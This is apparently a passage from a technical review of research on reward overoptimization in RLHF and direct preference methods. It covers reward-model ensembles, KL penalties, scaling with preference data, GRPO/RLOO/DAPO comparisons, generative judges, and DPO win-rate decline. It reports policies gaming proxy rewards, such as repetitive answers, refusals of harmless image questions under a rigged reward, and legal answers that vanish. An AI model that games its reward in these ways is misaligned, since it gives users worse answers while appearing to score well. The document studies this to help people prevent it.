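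Gao and colleagues note that the formula can't hold for a large number of rounds, because the fitted curve must break down below some minimum distance. The curve has infinite slope at the origin, and splitting a fixed total distance into more rounds makes each round shorter, so that it uses a steeper part of the curve. The predicted gold reward therefore increases without limit as the number of rounds grows. If the slope at the origin were finite, the gold reward would be bounded. With a curve of the best-of-n shape, for example, splitting a distance $d$ into more rounds would never yield more than $\alpha d$. The predicted gain from extra rounds thus depends on the part of the PPO curve that fits worst.

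The assumption of constant coefficients is also doubtful, because comparisons become harder as responses improve. In the helpful-and-harmless experiments, the final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of test pairs from the original data, but in only 67% of pairs from policies trained in later rounds. When a reward model has to rank uniformly good answers, its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may be worse at the start of each round than at the start of the previous one.

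## Later gold-reward experiments with other reward models and optimizers

Gao and colleagues studied GPT-3 models and a single reinforcement learning algorithm, and later researchers repeated their experimental design with other models and optimizers. The rise and fall of gold reward under PPO has replicated well. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with Pythia, an open family of language models. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues reproduced it in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) with OPT, another open family, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

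The best-of-n downturn was harder to reproduce. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 samples per prompt and had difficulty observing it unless they deliberately corrupted a quarter of the preference labels. With cleaner labels, gold reward may peak only at sample counts too large to be practical.

### Reward model ensembles under both methods

Coste and colleagues tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

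Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. The team combined their scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score (worst-case optimization), or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement (uncertainty-weighted optimization):

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\text{variance}_i\, R_i(x,y)$$

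Suppose four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0. A second response that all five models score at 1.5 would lose to the first under the mean but beat it under the other two rules. However, if all five models overrate a response by the same amount, none of the rules corrects the error.

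Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward of best-of-n by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization, but optimizing the ensemble's mean reward still led to it when the labels were noisy.

In PPO, both conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. The table shows the share of prompts for which, with noisy labels, the gold model scored the final response obtained with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble higher than the one obtained with a single reward model. A value of 50% would mean the ensemble had no benefit.

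| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61% | 59% |
| 44 million | 58% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 74% | 63% |

Ensembles therefore helped both methods, and neither benefited more at every size.

With PPO, the two conservative rules also needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The combination prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing gold reward, even when the runs were extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower.

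Coste and colleagues don't explain why PPO needed the penalty and best-of-n didn't, but shared errors may be the reason. The five models had the same pretraining and data, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which disagreement among them can't reveal. Best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats and could choose only among the reference policy's own responses, whereas PPO could keep moving toward text that all five models overrate. The uncertainty penalty did keep the policy where the models agreed, but agreement among such similar models is weak evidence of accuracy. With noisy labels, the variance among the models grew by about 20% during PPO with the uncertainty penalty, compared with roughly 150% when the policy optimized their mean reward.

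Ahmed and colleagues tested an ensemble that needs less compute, a single network with three final layers, and used the lowest of the three layers' scores as the reward. Under PPO it achieved about the same gold reward as three separate models. They also cite evidence that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately, which fits the shared-error explanation.

In the sample answers, best-of-n and PPO exploit a single reward model differently. On a question about the closest airport to Seattle, the best-of-n answer named the right airport and added an irrelevant claim about direct flights from San Francisco. The PPO answer also named the right airport, but then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub for many airlines. Long, repetitive answers were typical of PPO with a single reward model. Best-of-n answers stayed short, as expected when every candidate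 comes from the unchanged reference policy.

Results from Coste and colleagues' five 44-million-parameter reward models count against the 2022 conjecture that a reward model's robustness depends only on its validation loss. The model with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did, so a developer couldn't have used the loss to pick the most robust of the five. The losses differed only slightly, however, and the conjecture may still hold for larger differences.

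### Whether a KL penalty helps

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that a KL penalty raises the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but leaves the gold reward unchanged. Much of the conflict comes from a difference in measurement. Gao and colleagues compared penalized and unpenalized runs at the same KL divergence, while Coste and colleagues compared the gold reward at the end of runs of fixed length. A penalty that keeps the policy near the point where gold reward peaks will improve the final gold reward of a long run, even if it doesn't increase the gold reward at any given KL divergence.

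On this reading, the ensemble corrects some of the reward model's errors, so the gold reward falls later or more slowly and a light penalty is enough to restrain the policy. With a single reward model, the fall begins sooner, and the penalty has to be so heavy that it also prevents some of the real gain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument, calling the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the proxy.

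The right penalty is also hard to choose in practice. Coste and colleagues plotted each method with the penalty that gave the best final gold reward, which a developer without a gold model can't identify. The right value doesn't transfer well either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1 for four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. For two of them, the value came from a sweep that included zero, so some penalty was better than none in that setting. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

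The distances in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n and PPO curves can't be compared directly. For best-of-n they used the standard formula, but for PPO they estimated the KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the trained and initial policies. This estimate is accurate for small changes and much too high for large ones. If every sampled response had become $e^{10}$ times likelier, the true divergence would be 10 nats and the estimate 50. If they applied the estimate to whole responses, as they write it, the cutoff of 150 in their PPO plots corresponds to a true divergence of at most about 17 nats.

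### How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The formula comes from a simple model of selection. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the about $2pM$ relevant responses in the dataset. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the gain is at most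 $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The distance limit separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The researchers also constructed a dataset by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair, which reveals the full ranking. For large $M$ and $K$, the resulting gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound, even with random errors in the labels.

In this model, the useful distance grows with $\log M$, and optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore adds only about 0.7 nats of useful distance. In best-of-n, doubling $n$ increases the distance by about the same amount, so the sensible number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

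Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama 3.3 and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. The size gap is much wider than in 2022, and the use of different model families makes shared errors less likely but still possible. The reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated the responses for between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To evaluate each proxy, the team sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$ up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats.

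They then fitted ten such peaks with $a + b f(M)$ for several functions $f$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the fits were:

| Function of M | R², best-of-n | R², tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.564 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but ten points can't easily distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Under $\log M$, every doubling of the comparisons would raise the peak by the same amount, whereas under $\sqrt{\log M}$ the doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 would add about three-quarters as much as the doubling from 600 to 1,200. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951 for $\sqrt{\log M}$ in best-of-n). The larger proxies favor $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the team's statistical tests support it for noiseless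 labels.

The near-identical results for best-of-n and the tilted policy are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues never trained a tilted policy. They reweighted the same 8,192 responses to each prompt and averaged the gold rewards, so both columns of the table show ways of selecting from one pool with one set of scores. A policy trained with PPO can write responses that are not in the pool, as the repetitive airport answer illustrates. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

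The experiment also differs from the theory, which assumes that the policy knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons. In the experiment, every response the policy chooses from is new, and the reward model has to generalize to it. The team also trained each proxy for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore gave the proxy a single update and the largest gave it 500, so training length increased with the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had separated the two by training repeatedly on small datasets, and extra passes didn't help. Without a similar check, the law describes the combined effect of more data and longer training.

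Earlier reward models stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold doesn't seem to hold in the later experiments. The new datasets start well below that number, and the smooth curve makes a sudden jump unlikely.

### Differences among policy-gradient algorithms

By 2026 many researchers had replaced PPO with algorithms that need no value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares it with the average of the other responses and doesn't divide:

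$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} \qquad\qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \text{mean}_{j\neq i}\, r_j$$

Suppose one response in a group of eight gets a reward of 5 and the other seven get −1. RLOO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it about 2.6. If that response's reward were 50 instead, its advantage would rise to 51 under RLOO but stay at about 2.6 under GRPO. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in a token's probability.

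Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three algorithms on models that answer questions about images. They wrote a deliberately bad reward that gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for length. They then used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge how many of the trained policies' responses were reward hacks, such as refusals of harmless questions.

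| Policy size | GRPO | RLOO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 48–53% | 67–68% | 67.2% |
| 4 billion | 48–53% | 67–68% | 48.5% |
| 8 billion | 48–53% | 67–68% | 45.5% |

(For GRPO and RLOO, the figures are the ranges across all three sizes.)

The choice of algorithm affected the outcome, and the ranking changed with model size. DAPO did about as badly as RLOO at 2 billion parameters and slightly better than GRPO at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to overoptimization to its division by the standard deviation, which weakens extreme rewards, though they didn't test this step separately.

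A simpler explanation is that the algorithms raise the proxy reward at different speeds. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO reached a high proxy reward fastest and GRPO slowest. An algorithm that takes longer to find the rewarded sentence will produce fewer refusals after the same amount of training. Comparing the algorithms at equal proxy reward, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and PPO, might narrow the gap. The runs also differed in their KL penalty, which RLOO's subtracted from the reward. The results therefore show which algorithm does less harm under one training schedule, but they don't establish that GRPO gets more true quality from a given amount of optimization.

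The test also does not reproduce the usual overoptimization curve. It used no learned reward model, and its reward had no accurate part for the policy to learn first. It measures how fast an algorithm exploits a reward that is wrong from the start, while most reward models are roughly accurate until the policy moves too far from its starting point.

### Generative reward models and online DPO

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict instead of calculating a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, which is not a policy-gradient method. In each iteration, the current policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. Unlike ordinary DPO, this method uses the judge as a separate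 proxy throughout training, so the policy can exploit the judge's errors on newly written text.

The gold model had 32 billion parameters, and the proxy judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion. Some proxies answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. To measure quality, the team had the gold model compare stories from different points in training and converted the results to Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

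In one run, the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Between those steps, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The policy at step 320 would beat the one at step 460 in about 85% of comparisons judged by the gold model. The 2022 experiments showed the same pattern with a different kind of reward model and a different optimizer.

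Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Those policies' ratings also fell less from peak to final, by an average of 60 points compared with 130. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. In another experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Developers can't use accuracy on a fixed dataset to find where a judge errs once the policy starts writing unusual stories.

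Larger judges generally produced better policies, in agreement with the 2022 results. With a policy of 4 billion parameters and judges that answered immediately, the gold peak rose from 1,488 with a judge of the same size to 1,719 with a judge of 14 billion. (These ratings come from a different set of comparisons than the 803 above, so the numbers aren't on the same scale.)

The 2022 finding that policy size hardly matters looks less secure. Under a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter policy reached a higher peak around step 130. Larger policies did better in a different experiment by Yao and colleagues, which used GRPO and a hand-written reward that favored refusals. The share of hacked responses fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Neither result directly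 contradicts the 2022 finding, because training steps aren't KL distances. But a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps can't assume that a schedule tuned on a small policy suits a large one.

### A fall in accuracy at a very small logged KL

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report what looks like overoptimization at a very small KL divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but did not depend on the answer. By step 45 of 476, accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.33 at a logged KL of 0.007. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies reached a KL of several nats before their gold reward declined.

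The logged KL divergence is probably an average per token. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the standard GRPO objective, as given in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), estimates the divergence at each token and averages over the response. Completions grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in its second half. At those lengths, 0.00725 per token is 1.0 to 1.8 nats per response.

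Pinsker's inequality supports this reading, because it limits the change in any event's probability to $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. If the KL figure covered whole responses, training could have changed the expected accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, far less than the 17 that Sahoo and Shenk observed. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, because the test set had only 84 questions and the fall amounts to 14 fewer correct answers. Either way, the result is poor evidence for overoptimization at a distance near zero.

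The final result is much firmer. On 320 other questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Most of that fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The reward favored longer responses, which grew until they hit the 256-token limit, and the required answer came last. The policy may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut the answers off. Since this was a single run with a reward unrelated to correctness, it can't show where a learned reward model would begin to fail.

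### The gold model as a stand-in for people

Most of these experiments need a gold model because stories and general advice have no exact answer keys like those for the legal questions. A gold model also lets experimenters control the source of error, whereas with human raters nobody knows which labels are wrong. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on the same comparisons in the same order and changed only the labels, 33.6% of which differed in the noisy version, so they could attribute the difference in results to label noise. Coste and colleagues could do the same for the labels they flipped.

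This control doesn't make the gold model a good judge of what people want. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They have no agreement figure for stories written by optimized policies, where agreement matters most. In a run where the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the peak gold rating. People who read more than one of these stories might well have rated the policy lower.

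The preference for judges that answer immediately may also depend on the gold model, which is itself a Qwen3 model that answers immediately. Raychev and colleagues had a larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the immediate judge in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking. The larger model was also from the Qwen3 family, and no people rated the stories.

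## Win-rate experiments on DPO, IPO and SLiC

Ordinary direct preference methods have no separate proxy reward, so experiments on them can track only the quality of the responses. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies with DPO, IPO and SLiC, measured how far each policy had moved from its reference policy, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with responses from the dataset. They used each policy's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, in place of the gold reward.

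The models were trained to summarize Reddit posts using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on the same kind of summary. The team trained each size with each loss at seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 runs. Each run made one pass through the data, with four checkpoints saved along the way. Each policy summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries in pairs, shown in random order because judge models tend to favor one position. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between individual policies mean little and conclusions should rest on the pattern across runs.

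### Rise and fall within one epoch

Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With small values of $\beta$, which allow the policy to move far from the reference policy, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, the KL divergence kept growing and the win rate declined. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, or about 23,000 pairs, each seen once. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates.

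Training on the remaining 69,000 pairs made these policies worse, although Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons improve a reward model. The two results are compatible because a developer can add data to a separate reward model without optimizing the policy any harder. In a DPO run, each additional pair also optimizes the policy further, moving it away from the reference policy.

The smallest policies did worst. At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected where gold reward peaked, but they kept the reward model the same as they increased policy size. In a direct method, the policy is also the reward model, so using a larger policy is more like using a larger proxy reward model, which did reduce overoptimization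 in the 2022 experiments.

IPO was the most resistant of the three losses to overoptimization. It ended at lower KL divergences for the same $\beta$, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate declined little or not at all. This fits the argument for its quadratic loss, but the advantage seems to disappear after careful tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same summarization task, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO 91.4%. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult instructions, their 8-billion-parameter models scored 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO. IPO may mainly reduce the harm from a badly chosen setting.

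Comparisons at equal $\beta$ also need care because $\beta$ both sets the size of the gap that the loss targets and multiplies the gradient, so lowering it makes each update smaller. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that, at a fixed learning rate, the distance a policy moves can therefore start small at very low $\beta$, rise to a maximum as $\beta$ increases, and then shrink again. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales gradients and should weaken this effect, and in their runs $\beta$ did control the final KL divergence. With other training settings, a low $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a large distance.

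### Two curves that fit equally well

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The fit is therefore weak evidence that direct methods overoptimize in the same way as PPO.

Comparing the curves' shapes explains both results. Each formula has two coefficients, so the position and height of the peak determine the whole curve. Let $x$ be the distance $d$ divided by its value at the peak. Dividing each formula by its peak gain gives $2x - x^2$ for the best-of-n form, $x(1-\log x)$ for the PPO form, and $2x^2 - x^4$ for a quadratic in KL without a constant term.

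| Distance relative to the peak | Best-of-n form | PPO form | Quadratic in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | −8 |

The quadratic in KL fits poorly because it rises too slowly at first and then falls too steeply. This shows that quality rises early and falls gently when plotted against $d$, as it does in both other forms. Between half and one and a half times the peak distance, those two forms differ by at most 14% of the peak gain. If the best policy gained 20 points of win rate, the difference would be about 3 points, no more than the standard error of a single measurement. The two forms separate clearly only at about twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

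The experiment therefore shows that win rate peaks under direct methods, but not that it follows the PPO curve rather than the best-of-n curve. A better fit for one formula would be weak evidence about the mechanism, because Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error. The fitted coefficients also can't be compared with theirs, because their curves start at a gold reward of zero, while a reference policy already wins some comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues' fine-tuned starting model, for example, won 35.6% of its comparisons.

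### Newer and larger models

Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern for DPO and SLiC with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The closest later replication, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used a gold reward model instead of GPT-4 and started its policies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of the variants meant to restrain it peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

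Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the loss on each pair by the probability of its two responses under the current policy relative to the reference policy. These weights shrink as the policy moves away from the recorded responses, so training slows automatically. At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy settled at $d \approx 5.5$, or 30 nats, without a decline. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusted $\beta$ separately for each pair and reached a higher best win rate than DPO on Gemma 2. Both results suggest that the position and height of the peak depend on both the pairs and how training uses them.

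Evidence from larger models is less direct. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with DPO over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting scored 176 Elo points above the fine-tuned starting point and about 295 above the worst setting. The worst policy was therefore about 119 points below the starting point and would lose to it in roughly two-thirds of comparisons. However, the paper reports scores by training setting, not by KL divergence. The results show that DPO can leave recent models worse than they started, but some of that harm may come from unstable training at high learning rates.

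The largest model in these experiments is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mentioned briefly in the training details of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a dataset of preferences from several countries. In one condition, DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ made the model count upward or repeat itself at the end of its answers, and the developers had to raise $\beta$ to 0.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for the same purpose kept $\beta = 0.05$. Greater size therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to overoptimization, even though the larger Pythia models held up better. But the learning rate was 40 times the one used for the Pythia models, so the collapse is little evidence of where a run with a lower learning rate would peak.

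### Length

Human raters often prefer longer answers, and DPO amplifies this bias in its training data. Earlier work had found that DPO policies kept writing longer responses after their win rate had stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO loss and tested it on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected policies won more often when the comparison controlled for length. But their win rate still rose and fell, and they did worse than ordinary DPO where $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far from the reference model. Length-corrected DPO also peaked early and declined in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The policy can therefore still go wrong in ways that the length correction doesn't prevent.

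To measure how much each policy relied on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts and regressed the log-ratio in the implicit reward on the number of tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error}$$

The $R^2$ of this regression is the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length explains. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was small. The proposed explanation is limited capacity. Length is easy to learn and predicts many of the labels, so a weak model, or one that can't move far from its reference policy, learns it first and has little capacity left for subtler features. It then applies what it learned about length to lengths and texts that the data never covered.

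This explanation is plausible, but part of the correlation would appear even without a preference for length. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. When the response is sampled from the trained policy, the expected contribution of each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer responses therefore tend to have larger log-ratios under any policy that has moved away from the reference policy. The difference between model sizes is better evidence for the hypothesis than the correlation itself.

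### Training metrics and quality

Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC between win rate and accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. This matters to developers without a judge, who would naturally look at accuracy instead. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better than accuracy as an indicator of win rate.

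Mahadik and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models and a wider range of tests. Across their five model sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and overall benchmark performance was only 0.14. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks. The correlation is weak partly because $\beta$ appears in the loss, so losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't on the same scale. But even at a fixed $\beta$, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

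The relationship can also be strongly negative. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) swept $\beta$ on three 7-billion-parameter models and compared the preference margin, which DPO is trained to widen, with performance on logic problems. For LLaMA 2 the correlation was −0.91, so selecting the policy with the largest margin would have picked one of the worst reasoners. Mistral did well on the logic problems only in a narrow band around $\beta = 0.01$, while Qwen 1.5's performance changed smoothly with $\beta$. A threshold found on one model family may therefore not work for another.

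### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

DPO rewards a gap between two responses, and it can widen the gap while making both of them less likely. Developers often see this happen: the probability of the preferred responses falls during training, as if the method were unlearning the good examples. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fall is to be expected. The reference policy has usually been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so they resemble samples from it. Averaging $h_\theta(y_w)$, the change in a preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference policy, then gives approximately

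$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(y_w)\big] \approx -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. To the extent that the approximation holds, any move away from the reference makes the average preferred response less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this quantity, win rate rose and then fell, as before. Likelihood falls both while win rate improves and while it later declines, so a falling likelihood isn't by itself a sign of trouble.

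In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined where in a response probability is lost. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the worst-affected token in a response typically lost about 10. A drop of 10 in a single token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities don't change. This explains how the measured likelihood can collapse while the policy still writes good text.

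Raising the likelihood of preferred responses can do more harm than letting it fall. Im and colleagues also trained the Llama model with an extra loss term that raises this likelihood. The model won 4.1% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 21.7% with DPO alone and 18.8% before training. It won 25.0% with a gentler term that only keeps the total probability of the two responses in each pair near its original value.

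When training lowers the probability of recorded responses, the probability of other responses must rise. Rafailov and colleagues tracked this shift in a toy problem, a tree with three choices at each of three steps, whose 27 possible paths can all be listed. They fine-tuned a small network on three of the paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, substantial probability shifted to paths absent from the network's training data, and the paths in the preference pair often became less likely. Results also varied considerably between repeated DPO runs. The paper proves that many different policies fit the same data equally well, which would explain this variation. A single preference is an extreme case, but real datasets also contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

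### Warning signs in the token probabilities

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how much likelihood a model can lose before its outputs get worse. They trained Cohere's Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each, and used a separate reward model to compare the outputs with those of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best policies were in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected ones. For DPO and IPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, very wide gaps coincided with declining quality after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch.

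Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity. Policies that assigned less probability to the recorded responses produced more varied outputs and did better on new prompts. But policies that assigned them more probability scored better on two sets of trivia questions, which tested factual recall. The best stopping point therefore depends on what the model is for. The likelihood of preferred responses had no significant correlation with average output length at either model size, so length did not explain the pattern.

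Two quantities that can be measured without a judge were warning signs of the decline. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when they have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. At the start, the tokens of preferred responses dominate. Training lowers their probabilities towards those of the alternatives, and entropy rises. If training continues, the preferred tokens become less likely than the alternatives, a few of these come to dominate, and entropy falls again. Under DPO and IPO, the peak in entropy often coincided with the peak in quality.

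The second quantity is the total probability of those ten tokens. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while quality fell, but the total probability shrank. The policy was spreading its choices over many unlikely tokens, which can make a model slip into another language mid-answer. A developer would have to watch both quantities, since the useful indicator depended on the loss. Shi and colleagues found the indicators by inspecting finished runs and saw them again with another dataset and a larger model. They propose stopping training automatically when entropy falls below a threshold, but choosing that threshold in advance is harder than recognizing a turning point afterwards.

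### What the proxy is in a direct method

The implicit reward is the obvious proxy in DPO, but it behaves differently from a reward model's score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

When measured on the policy's own new responses, the implicit reward rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference, whether those responses are good or bad. Plotting it against falling quality would therefore only show that quality falls with distance. When measured on recorded pairs, the implicit reward does test what the policy has learned, but it barely correlates with win rate. Neither measurement is an independent score that the policy learns to exploit, unlike the fixed reward model in PPO.

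This makes the decline look like ordinary overfitting, as does the fact that the training procedure is supervised learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes overfitting, where a model has learned from data too narrow for the test, from over-optimization, where it has relied too heavily on an external signal. An overfitted model usually memorizes examples it has seen many times and then fails on new ones of the same kind. In the Pythia results, however, the decline began during the first pass through the data, and loss on held-out pairs didn't reveal it. A policy can rank recorded summaries correctly and still write bad ones, because ranking only tests it on text written by others.

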